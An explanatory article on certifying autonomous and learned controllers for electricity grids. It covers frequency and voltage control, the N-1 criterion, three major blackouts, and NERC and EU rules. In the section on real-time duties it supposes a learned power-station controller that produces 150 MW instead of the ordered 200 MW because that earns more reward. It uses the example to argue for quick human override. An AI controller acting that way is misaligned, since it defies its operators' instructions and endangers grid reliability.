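# Certifying autonomous control of power grids and other energy infrastructure

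## How is a power grid controlled, and what would it mean to certify an autonomous controller?

A power grid carries electricity from power stations, wind farms and solar plants to customers. Transmission system operators, the companies that run its high-voltage part, keep it within physical limits using staffed control rooms and a great deal of automatic equipment. Some of that equipment is already autonomous, meaning that it chooses and carries out control actions without a person approving each one. Researchers now want to give more decisions to learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation rather than from hand-written rules. They have similar plans for power stations and gas networks. Certifying such a controller would mean that an authorised party formally finds that it meets stated requirements, most of which come from the physics of the grid.

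### Frequency, voltage and line loading

Grids run on alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators on a connected grid turn in step, and the frequency is in effect their shared speed. The grid itself stores very little energy. If customers draw more power than the generators feed in, the difference comes out of the generators' spinning mass, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. A comparison in NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) may help: pumps fill an open tank, customers drain it, and somebody has to hold the water level almost constant. The level is the frequency. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, though this document only explains and binds nobody.)

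The tolerances for grid frequency are narrow. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a binding law on how operators run transmission systems, sets the standard range for continental Europe at 50 millihertz either side of 50 Hz. After a sudden imbalance of up to 3,000 MW, the frequency should settle within 200 millihertz of 50 Hz.

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage, roughly the electrical pressure, differs from place to place. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Too much reactive power in one area raises the voltage there. For most of continental Europe's highest-voltage lines, the permitted range is 0.90 to 1.05 times the nominal value, or 360 to 420 kV on a 400 kV network. The EU regulation allows a higher ceiling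 in Spain of 1.0875 times nominal, or 435 kV. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) explains that operators hold voltage within limits to avoid damaging grid equipment and customers' devices, and to keep generators and lines from disconnecting automatically, or tripping.

Heat limits how much load a line can carry. Current warms the conductor, which sags as it gets hot and eventually suffers damage. Because heating takes time, operators can permit a higher load for a short period. Power divides among the available paths according to physics, so when one line goes out of service, its flow shifts to the others immediately.

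### Who or what acts, from milliseconds to months

| Layer | Time scale | What happens | Who or what decides today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Milliseconds | Breakers cut off a faulty line or machine | A machine, on preset thresholds |
| Primary frequency response | Seconds | Generators change output as frequency moves | A machine, on a fixed formula |
| Automatic generation control | Seconds to minutes | A control centre signals generators to raise or lower output | A machine on a fixed formula, plus manual adjustments |
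| Dispatch and topology control | Minutes | Operators move generation, switch lines, adjust load | A person, with software advice |
| Planning | Hours to a year | Engineers schedule outages and set limits | People, using simulation |

A protection relay measures current or voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when the reading crosses a threshold that engineers chose beforehand. No person could react to a short circuit in time, and EU law requires network operators to use automatic protection. Some grids also have remedial action schemes, which detect predefined grid conditions and take corrective action, such as disconnecting generators.

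Primary response is the work of governors, which resemble the cruise control in a car. As a generator slows, its governor feeds more energy to the turbine, in proportion to the fall in frequency. Engineers call the slope of that response droop. With a typical droop of 5% on a 60 Hz grid, a fall of 3 Hz would call up the machine's full output, so the extra power is

ΔP = P_max × (fall in frequency ÷ 3 Hz).

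When the frequency falls by 0.06 Hz, a 500 MW generator therefore adds 10 MW, if it has that much to spare. Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency steady below 60 Hz, so another mechanism has to restore it.

That job falls to automatic generation control (AGC). Software in the control centre gathers readings every few seconds and works out how far its own area is out of balance. The measure is the area control error, or ACE. Leaving out small corrections for meters and clocks, NERC gives it as

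ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency),

where B, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, expresses the area's duty to support the frequency. Take an area with B = −50 that has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW while the frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. Its ACE is −10 + 5 = −5 MW. It should generate 5 MW more, even though the frequency is slightly high, because it is leaning on its neighbours by more than its duty to pull the frequency down would excuse.

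EU law even specifies how these controllers must respond. Governors that supply primary reserves must respond in proportion to the frequency deviation, though reserves that relays switch on may respond in steps instead. In continental and Nordic Europe, the central controller must have "proportional-integral behaviour", meaning that its output depends on both the present error and the accumulated error. On a plain reading, a neural network that had learned a different response would not qualify, however well it performed.

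At the scale of minutes, people take over. When a limit is under threat, control-room staff can redispatch generation, reconfigure the network, or adjust load, according to Cassiadoro and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Energy. Reconfiguring the network, or topology control, means changing how lines and substations connect to redirect power flows. They found that it is often underused because control rooms typically have no application that works out which switching would help. At this timescale, machine learning mostly serves to advise operators. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes decision-support systems that give operators insights and recommendations but leave the decision to them.

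The control room works with limits and prepared responses that come from earlier planning studies. Seasonal studies begin up to a year ahead, and studies of planned outages begin up to 45 days ahead. Planners run further studies for the coming week and the next day as forecasts improve.

Much of the grid already runs without human approval, on rules that an engineer can write down in a line or two. It can be weak where operators must respond by hand to a fast event. On 28 April 2025, voltage in Spain rose quickly and generators began to disconnect. According to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, three tripping events removed about 2,010 MW in the 20 seconds from 12:32:57. Four seconds later, the last alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had opened.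 Spain's grid had shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. About 58% of that capacity was on at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic load shedding ran but could not help, because the problem was high voltage and unloading the lines raises voltage further.

The panel found no single cause, and also faulted the voltage control of conventional generators and many protection settings. Restoring power took up to 16 hours in some places, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. The blackout is a good argument for more automation, but less so for learned controllers, because a better fixed rule would have been an improvement. Many Spanish wind and solar plants were following a fixed rule that tied their reactive power to their output and ignored voltage. ENTSO-E says the remedies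 are already technically feasible.

### The N-1 criterion

Operators have to plan for failures in advance. The N-1 criterion requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component.

In a simple example, a town gets all its power over two identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW. Demand is 150 MW, so each line carries 75 MW and every control-room reading is within limits. If one line fails, the other must carry the full 150 MW, 50% more than its limit. Its relay trips, and the town loses power. The system was therefore not N-1 secure at 150 MW, even though it was within limits before the failure. EU law calls this condition the alert state. To satisfy the N-1 criterion, the operator can bring no more than 100 MW into the town, half of the two lines' combined capacity.

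Short-term overload limits relax this a little. Suppose the surviving line can take 120 MW for 20 minutes. The operator may run at 120 MW if it has an action ready, such as starting a generator in the town, that takes 20 MW off the line within those 20 minutes. Under the European Commission's regulation, operators must simulate the failures on their list at least every 15 minutes. North American standards require a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. After a real failure, the operator must treat the weakened grid as the new normal and restore its margin against the next loss as soon as possible. The EU rule allows exceptions, including while the operator prepares and carries out a remedial action, and when the consequences would be only local.

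"Any single component" is shorthand, because in practice operators test a list of contingencies. The test is only as reliable as that list and the network model used. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe a European case in which one coupler opened inside a substation, which split the substation in two, overloaded several lines and broke the system into two islands within 20 seconds. This was a known N-1 contingency, but the studies had missed it because their network model left out the switches inside substations.

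### Learned controllers

Suppose software takes over keeping the two-line town secure. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes (flows, voltages, demand, the position of each breaker) to the action it takes. The droop formula is also a policy, and it is simple enough to check with a calculator.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The controller acts on a simulated grid and receives a reward after every step, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the average total reward. A designer might award 1 point for each step in which the town has power and subtract 10 for each overload. After many simulated runs, the policy is usually stored as a large set of numerical weights in a neural network. The training algorithm sets these weights rather than a programmer, and nobody can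 tell what the policy is by reading them.

A good average score is not enough to certify a policy. In this scheme, a policy that overloads a line once in a thousand steps scores very well, because it loses an average of only a hundredth of a point per step against a gain of nearly one. An operator bound by the N-1 criterion cannot accept it on that score, because the criterion applies to every listed failure regardless of the average. The training data add to the problem. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that grid records consist mostly of normal operation, and that the large disturbances that matter most make up only a very small share.

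"Autonomous" and "learned" are separate properties. A governor is autonomous but follows a formula. A machine-learning model may forecast demand while a person still makes every decision. Controllers that are both autonomous and learned are the hard ones to certify.

### Three meanings of "safe"

A safe controller might be one that does not hurt people, does not damage equipment, or does not cut off supply. These goals can conflict. A relay that trips a line protects the equipment but interrupts supply. Under-frequency load shedding deliberately blacks out some customers so that the rest keep their power. In Spain, protection systems worked as intended by disconnecting generators when the voltage at their terminals went too high, and the combined result was a blackout across two countries.

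The N-1 criterion covers equipment and supply fairly directly but barely addresses harm to people. A controller that closes a breaker on a line where a crew is working could stay within every electrical limit and still kill someone. Losing supply can also kill people, in hospitals for instance, so the three meanings of safety are not fully independent. Any claim that a controller is safe has to specify which harm the controller will not cause.

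### Certification and its neighbours

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised party that a product, person or system meets stated requirements. The EU's rules on system operation require it of people, specifically the employees who operate the transmission system in real time.

In a conformity assessment, the maker of a product or an outside body shows that the product meets legal or technical requirements. The EU's prequalification process for primary frequency reserves works much like one. A provider applies to the transmission operator, which has eight weeks to check that the application is complete and then three months to decide. The operator must reassess at least every five years, and sooner if the equipment changes. It is not obvious from the rules whether retraining a learned controller would count as a change of equipment.

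A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the two-line town, the claim might be that the controller never leaves the town exposed to a single line failure for more than 15 minutes. The evidence might be simulations, a trial in which operators approved each action, and a tested fallback to manual control. If a data centre opens in the town, the setting has changed and the argument has to be redone.

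A safety certificate is a mathematical object, such as a Lyapunov or barrier function, rather than an official approval. Its existence proves that a model has a safety property. If the model gives each line a capacity of 100 MW and a heatwave cuts the real capacity to 90 MW, a line can overheat even though the proof is still valid.

A safety certificate can serve as evidence in a safety case, which an assessor examines during a conformity assessment before an authority certifies the result. For learned controllers on the grid, the stated requirements are often missing. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) found no widespread regulation of AI use in the electric sector. Its non-binding guidance is that high-consequence actions such as autonomous protection may need designs with a fallback and provision for manual control.

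## What makes certifying grid control different from certifying an aircraft or a car?

Certification for aircraft and cars applies to a design. An aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the airworthiness rules. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate, and the authority must approve major design changes. In the EU, national authorities approve types of car in a similar way. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the regulator checks afterwards. In all these systems, one company is responsible for a clearly defined product.

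A grid controller fits this pattern badly, but some of the reasons usually given are stronger than others. Three grid failures that were publicly investigated help show which ones.

### Stopping can make things worse

A self-driving car in trouble can usually slow down and pull over. A generator or a line can similarly disconnect to avoid damage, but the grid then loses whatever that equipment was contributing.

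On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy, cut power to an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled at about 14:14. The operators did not realise, because a healthy grid also produces no alarms. When the main server failed at 14:41, the stalled program moved to the backup server, as designed, and that server failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen, and nobody checked with the control room. Some chart recorders in the control room kept scrolling but drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

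Between 15:05 and 15:42, three 345 kV lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Their load moved to other lines, and at 16:05:57 a fourth line, Sammis-Star, tripped and set off the cascade. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

The technicians first heard about the alarm problem at 15:42. A complete restart of the control system turned out to be the only fix. The technicians discussed one with the operators but decided against it, because the grid already looked precarious and the operators would have seen even less of it during a restart.

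A car's designer can treat braking as a fallback that is nearly always acceptable, but no single action is as reliably safe on a grid. Leaving the grid alone was not safe in the 2003 North American blackout. Investigators concluded from their modelling that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted the cascade, which went on to interrupt 61,800 MW. FirstEnergy, the local utility, had no automatic scheme to do this when voltage fell, and its operators did not know that they needed to. But in Spain's 2025 blackout, cutting off demand could not help.

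Certifying grid control is less different from certifying an aircraft than it first appears. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its certification has to cover flying on and landing after a failure, a problem aviation authorities have handled for decades. The contrast is mainly with cars, which can usually stop safely, although stopping in a tunnel or a fast lane can be dangerous.

Some grid controllers can also stop without much harm. FirstEnergy's automatic generation control was down twice that afternoon, for 27 minutes in all, and the Task Force found no sign that this affected the blackout. Disconnection even helped in some ways. Relays that split the network kept the cascade out of the rest of eastern North America, and tripping also protected generators that the operators would need for the restart. A certifier therefore has to ask what the grid loses when a particular controller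 drops out, which may be very little at 10:00 and a city's power supply at 16:00.

### Nobody answers for the whole machine

An aircraft contains parts from many suppliers, but the holder of its type certificate is responsible for how they work together. No single organisation has that responsibility for a large grid. In 2003, FirstEnergy ran its own lines, while the Midwest ISO (MISO) monitored reliability across the region. MISO's software lacked live data for a line belonging to a third company, Dayton Power and Light, which kept MISO from noticing FirstEnergy's trouble earlier.

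The companies did not agree on how much power Sammis-Star could carry. FirstEnergy, which owned the line, used an emergency limit of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit that counts both real and reactive power. MISO and a neighbouring utility used 1,076 MVA. A load of 1,200 MVA would have been within FirstEnergy's limit but about 12% over the limit the others used. The Task Force could not establish when or why FirstEnergy had changed the figure without telling everyone concerned. A mathematical proof that a controller never overloads this line would have needed one of those limits.

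Aircraft from rival manufacturers also share airspace, and their collision-avoidance systems have to coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends. Authorities deal with this by standardising the interface between those systems. Grids have connection rules for the same purpose, and a transmission operator that enforces them is fairly close to being the integrator of the whole system.

The parts of a power grid are physically coupled much more tightly than separate aircraft or cars are. Two generators a thousand kilometres apart may turn in step and share every disturbance, while two aircraft at that distance have no effect on each other. The transmission operator also depends on settings inside equipment that it does not own and often cannot inspect.

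### Devices that pass their own tests can fail together

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California reached a corridor of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits by the end of the day. Protection equipment cleared them all normally. The short circuit at 11:45 lasted about 42 milliseconds and did not cut any solar plant off from the grid, but plants across a wide area lost 1,178 MW of solar generation, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

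The plants' inverters had stopped on their own. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into alternating current in step with the grid. To stay in step it tracks the voltage wave, and it works out the frequency from how quickly the wave moves through its cycle. A short circuit can make the wave jump forwards or backwards, and an inverter that measures over a very short time mistakes the jump for a change of frequency:

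apparent change in frequency = (jump in degrees ÷ 360) ÷ measuring time in seconds.

For example, a backward phase jump of 11 degrees measured over 10 milliseconds looks like a frequency drop of about 3 Hz. On a 60 Hz grid, that would put the reading below 57 Hz, the level at which many of these inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds. The true frequency never went below 59.867 Hz. This false reading accounted for about 700 MW of the loss. Roughly another 450 MW came from inverters that paused when the voltage dipped below 90% of nominal and then took about two minutes to return to full output.

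The inverters operated as their manufacturers had set them to. A table in NERC's reliability standard listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz. Manufacturers took this to mean that inverters were required to disconnect, and NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that they were only allowed to.

Installers also had to use inverters with a product certification called UL 1741. Its tests drew on a standard for small generators on local distribution networks, where engineers had mostly worried about generators that stayed connected too long. Passing them therefore didn't show that an inverter was suited to the transmission grid. NERC concluded that the certification requirement was putting inverters on the transmission grid that conflicted with NERC's reliability standard.

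One plant tripping by mistake would have had little effect, because operators hold reserves for the loss of their largest single source, in line with the N-1 criterion. At Blue Cut, one ordinary fault removed many sources at once, though none had failed in the usual sense. NERC's task force then simulated a California grid with much more solar power and found that a single fault could expose about 7,200 MW of inverters to low voltage. The task force recommended that paused inverters restore their output within five seconds.

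The manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to add a five-second delay before they trip on low frequency. That dealt with one mechanism. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* records further joint losses in 2024, including 1,046 MW in March and 698 MW in May, again after faults that protection had cleared properly. (WECC oversees reliability on the western North American grid.)

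Older equipment can fail in the same way. The relay on Sammis-Star divided voltage by current to get the apparent impedance, and tripped when the result was too low. A short circuit gives a low result because it lowers the voltage and raises the current, but a badly overloaded line on a weak grid can give one too. With voltage at 90.8% of nominal and current at 120% of the line's rating, apparent impedance falls to about 76% (0.908 ÷ 1.2) of its value at nominal voltage and rated current. As the 2003 cascade spread, many relays tripped on overloads as if they were short circuits. In eastern Canada, a scheme disconnected 380 MW of generation because the surge had effects similar to the loss of the line to New England. The scheme was built to respond to that loss, but the line was still in service.

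The strongest difference seems to be that a shared flaw can affect many grid devices at once. Thousands of cars or aircraft may also run the same flawed software, but the flaw usually appears in one vehicle at a time, and the authorities can then withdraw the rest, as they did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. On a grid, one disturbance reaches hundreds of devices within milliseconds, and the grid needs those devices immediately afterwards. If a vendor sold one learned controller to 200 solar plants, successful tests at each plant would reveal little about how the controllers would behave together.

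### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, attributed the blackout in Spain and Portugal to poor voltage control and said that some generators had not controlled voltage as they were supposed to. Its June 2025 findings rejected the theory that the grid had too little inertia, which is the resistance of heavy spinning machines to a change in frequency. In the days after the blackout, people had also suspected a cyberattack, a strange atmospheric phenomenon or too much renewable energy.

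Red Eléctrica was hardly neutral. EU rules require an expert panel to investigate a blackout of this size, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes a panel of 49 people led by two people from unaffected grid operators, one Austrian and one Hungarian. In its final report, published in March 2026, the panel agreed with Red Eléctrica about inertia but identified a wider range of causes.

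The trouble began about half an hour before the collapse, with two periods when power and voltage swung back and forth across the network. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's 472-page report, explains that Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors because the voltage had been low during parts of the swings.

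At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV, within the normal European range. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. A fixed rule tied their reactive power to their output, so they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar generation ramped down or disconnected, and some rooftop solar systems tripped.

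The three large trips came next, disconnecting 355 MW behind a transformer near Granada, 727 MW near Badajoz and 928 MW across several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher for the remaining plants. The direct-current link to France was the last connection to open, at 12:33:24. Until then it kept transferring constant power, as its operating mode required, while the grid around it collapsed. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

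Spain's rules allowed grid voltage to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Either limit might pass a review by itself, but together they meant that a grid at its permitted maximum was no more than 5 kV below the voltage at which its power stations could disconnect.

The Iberian blackout is a less clear example than Blue Cut because non-compliance also contributed. Some plants had protection set to trip at a lower voltage than required, or with no time delay. Several large conventional generators met their reactive-power target less than 75% of the time, and the rules set no financial penalty for missing it.

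The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. Some disagreement remains about the shunt reactors. The panel faulted their manual switching and recommended automating it. Red Eléctrica maintained that the reactors had operated correctly and could not replace the faster control that generators were required to provide.

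The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that the operator had already noticed the gap in renewable plants' duties and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements. An inspector applying the rules in force could have correctly passed one of those plants.

### Nobody can rehearse the disaster at full scale

Test pilots fly new aircraft to their design limits and carmakers crash cars into walls, but a grid operator cannot bring a region close to voltage collapse to see how a new controller reacts. Major outages are also too rare to provide many real examples. UKERC cites an average of one or two a year worldwide, each with its own combination of causes. The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by a cascade of overvoltage trips, so a controller trained only on records of earlier European blackouts would have had no example of it.

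Aviation partly shares this problem, because its most serious failures are too rare to measure by test flying. Aircraft engineers rely on analysis, component tests and simulation, and grid engineers can use many of the same methods. After the Blue Cut wildfire, inverter manufacturers played the recorded voltage waves back into their products and reproduced the false frequency reading in one model. Someone could have run that test before the fire, using an artificial jump in the voltage wave.

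Simulation of the whole grid has a mixed record. Investigators of the 2003 blackout built a model that matched measurements closely up to 16:10:40, nearly five minutes into the cascade. After that, they offered only their best hypotheses and warned that the events were so complex that a complete proof might never be possible. A certifier should probably trust simulations of how a controller prevents a cascade more than simulations of how it behaves during one.

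Near misses are much more common than blackouts. Once the Californian operators knew what to look for, they counted eleven sudden losses of solar generation between August 2016 and May 2017. The count was incomplete because their monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds and could miss brief drops. After the Iberian blackout, the European panel recommended that operators examine every unexpected generator trip in normal operation. Aviation has long learned from minor incidents in this way.

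### The plant is different every day

A grid's structure changes daily as lines and generators go in and out of service, whereas an airliner's structure stays the same from flight to flight, even though its payload, fuel and weather change. Several grid components can also fail in quick succession, as in 2003, when FirstEnergy lost three major lines in 36 minutes. A network with 1,000 components has 1,000 ways to lose one of them, 499,500 ways to lose two and about 166 million ways to lose three.

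The amount of power a line can safely carry also changes with the weather. FirstEnergy had calculated many of its emergency line ratings assuming a cooling wind of 6.3 feet per second. On the afternoon of the blackout, the wind in parts of the Akron area was between 0 and 2 feet per second. A controller that kept a line within its stated rating could still have exceeded what the line could safely carry in that wind.

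Changing conditions are the least distinctive of these differences, because a car also meets new roads, weather and pedestrians every day, and may receive new software long after its approval. Aviation usually deals with this by setting an operating envelope, a set of limits within which the approval holds, and a grid controller could have one too. It might act alone only with certain lines in service and a certain amount of solar power on the system, and otherwise hand over to a simpler rule or a person. But somebody has to know at each moment whether the grid is inside the envelope, and that can be difficult. In Ohio in 2003, the people responsible for knowing had frozen alarms, and nobody consulted their contingency-analysis tool, though it was probably running.

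### Evidence about the controller in its grid

If a certifier tests a learned controller by itself, the result could be correct but of little use, as happened with the Californian inverters. The certifier needs evidence of how the controller behaves in a particular grid, alongside the equipment that will run with it.

Tests of a grid controller should use the protection settings actually installed at neighbouring plants, because in Spain many differed from the documented settings. The tests should give the controller frozen or contradictory measurements, and line ratings on which two companies disagree. They should include many copies of the controller responding to the same fault. They should also show what happens to voltage and frequency if the controller disconnects at the worst moment, and what takes over from it.

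Aviation's practice of approving a design and each aircraft separately may be worth copying. A laboratory could test the product once, and a second approval could cover each installation and lapse when the surrounding grid changes enough. Whoever gives the second approval would need the authority and the data to do so. The transmission operator is the obvious candidate but lacks some of the data. The Iberian investigation found that neither transmission nor distribution operators could monitor most rooftop solar systems. The panel recommended that grid operators verify generators' protection settings and that companies share data under a permanent framework, so that legal negotiations would not delay the next investigation. According to Power Magazine, those recommendations are voluntary.

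## Which reliability rules already govern automatic control of the grid?

In North America, a reliability coordinator must review and approve each remedial action scheme, such as one that disconnects a generator when a line fails, before its owner can put it into service. The rules cover other automatic controllers mostly indirectly, through requirements for the company that runs them, the person on shift, or the device they run on. These rules were written for controllers with fixed logic.

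### How a NERC standard becomes binding

NERC's reliability rules were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one body to write mandatory standards. FERC certified NERC the following year. Industry committees draft a standard, the industry votes on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC approves it or sends it back.

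FERC can order NERC to address a problem, but it does not write the standards. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), for example, FERC approved eleven cybersecurity standards but objected to a clause that let companies excuse themselves from some requirements without telling anyone. It ordered NERC to set criteria for that exception and require companies to report using it, but let NERC decide how.

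NERC's standards bind companies. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in April 2024, reports over 1,800 registered entities and over 100 standards. Six regional bodies check compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Each company registers for one or more roles. A transmission operator runs the lines, a balancing authority matches generation to demand, and a reliability coordinator monitors a wide area and can give orders to the other two.

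NERC certifies individual control-room operators and some of these organisations, but it does not certify products, so a vendor cannot sell a "NERC-certified" controller. A company that installs a controller keeps all its duties, whatever the software does. NERC's 2024 comments list voltage control, load-frequency control and self-adjusting protection settings as possible uses of AI. Neither those comments nor NERC's later white paper on AI has legal force.

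### Remedial action schemes

The first version of NERC's rule on remedial action schemes never took effect. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, write that FERC called it "fill in the blank" because it required regional bodies to have a review procedure but didn't supply one. The current version, PRC-012-2, has applied since 1 January 2021. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) contains the text of the rule and NERC's explanation of it.

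| Step | Who does it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Review before a new or changed scheme enters service | Reliability coordinator | Four months, unless both sides agree otherwise |
| Re-evaluation against the present grid | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
| Analysis after the scheme operates, or fails to | Owner | 120 days, unless both sides agree otherwise |
| Plan to correct a deficiency | Owner | Six months |
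| Functional test | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for a "limited impact" scheme |

NERC gave the review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator sees the widest area and is less likely to have a stake in the scheme. The coordinator may consult others but makes the decision, and the scheme's owner must resolve every reliability issue the coordinator raises.

The two most important requirements cover failures within the scheme itself. The first applies when one part of the scheme malfunctions and sets it off needlessly. The grid must then remain stable, without a cascade, and keep within equipment ratings and voltage limits. The second applies when the triggering event is real but one part of the scheme has failed. The grid must still perform as well as the planning standards demand for that event.

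Owners often meet the second requirement by duplicating equipment, but they have other options. If a scheme has to shed 200 MW of demand, for example, the owner could arm five blocks of 50 MW, so that a single stuck breaker still leaves 200 MW shed, provided that shedding all 250 MW does no harm. In effect, PRC-012 applies the N-1 criterion to the controller itself. It covers the state of the grid after a scheme misfires, but sets no limit on how often that may happen.

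A scheme can count as "limited impact" if it could not cause or contribute to a cascade, instability or voltage collapse, either by misfiring or by failing to act. It is then exempt from both single-component requirements. One of NERC's examples is a scheme that trips a generating unit before it falls out of step with the grid. A failure there would trip nothing beyond the unit and its own connections.

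The intervals are long because the drafters weighed the cost of testing against the risk of hidden faults. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a compliance briefing from the Texas regional body, lists deadlines of 1 January 2026 for the first five-year evaluations of existing schemes and 1 January 2027 for the first six-year functional tests.

NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme excludes a lot of automatic control, including automatic generation control, governors, generators' voltage regulators, and controllers that remotely switch shunt reactors to regulate voltage where an operator would otherwise do it by hand. The last of these is roughly the automation that the Iberian panel recommended. A learned version of any of them could enter service without a PRC-012 review. The definition also describes a scheme as detecting "predetermined" conditions, but a learned controller that monitors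 a whole region may react to conditions that nobody determined beforehand. A utility could argue that such a controller falls outside the definition, though a reliability coordinator would have good reason to disagree.

### The operator on shift

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, PER-003-2, requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time positions with human operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. An uncertified person may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it.

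Software cannot hold the certificate, and it is not "personnel" whom an operator can supervise under that clause. It counts as a tool, as automatic generation control does now, and the company remains responsible for what the software does. PER-003 does not limit how much work a tool may do. On a plain reading, a transmission operator could comply with one certified person watching software that does all the switching.

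A related training rule, PER-006-1, may be harder to satisfy. As NERC explains it, staff who control a power plant in real time must learn how protection systems and remedial action schemes work and how these may affect the plant. An instructor can quickly explain a rule such as "if this line opens, unit 2 trips", but it is less clear what they would teach about a neural network beyond what it has done in simulations.

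### Duties in real time

The TOP standards cover transmission operations and the IRO standards cover reliability coordination. Several of them address failures seen in 2003. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires an operator with two different limits to use the more restrictive one. That rule would have prohibited FirstEnergy from using its higher limit for the Sammis-Star line. Operators must also notify their reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of unplanned outages of monitoring or control equipment lasting 30 minutes or more.

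NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* contain requirements for monitoring and analysis tools. Control centres now need a separate monitor, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked, to alert operators when the alarm software has failed.

Transmission operators and reliability coordinators are both responsible for the 30-minute assessment, as NERC (2017) explained in guidance on an earlier version of the rules. A transmission operator must also monitor the status of remedial action schemes in its area. The operator would then know whether a learned scheme was switched on, but not whether the scheme's decisions still suited the grid.

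These standards establish a chain of command. Generator operators must follow the transmission operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (IRO-001-4) contains a matching duty to obey the reliability coordinator. If a transmission operator tells a power station to produce 200 MW and the station's learned controller selects 150 MW because that earns a higher reward, the company must still deliver 200 MW. An autonomous controller at a power station therefore needs a way for a person to overrule it quickly, though no standard describes one.

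NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel. If software in a control centre sent the same command on its own, the recipient might not have the same legal duty to obey it. Texas RE's *2026 CMEP IP Update* reports that regulators added operating instructions and the related communication rules to their priorities for 2026.

### Cyber standards and changes that nobody records

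NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards apply to computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They cover matters such as access, passwords, software patches and staff vetting. Tom Alrich, who has blogged about them since 2013, points out in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that the standards contain nothing for or against AI, because almost all of them predate generative AI.

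CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, comes closest to governing updates to a learned controller. The version now in force, CIP-010-4, requires companies to keep a baseline for each more important system. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the application software and its version, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. Companies must authorise any change that departs from this baseline and check that security still works. For the highest-impact systems, they must also test the change first and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

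*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, warns that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing this baseline. For example, version 7.2 of a program might load its neural network from a data file. If the vendor sends a new file with different weights, the program is still version 7.2 with the same ports and patches, so the baseline may not change, although the controller now trips generators under different conditions. If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the utility might not know about the update.

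A careful utility could list a model's weights as custom software, so that any new weights file would count as a change. That would close much of the gap for models the utility runs on its own machines, but the standard does not clearly require this listing.

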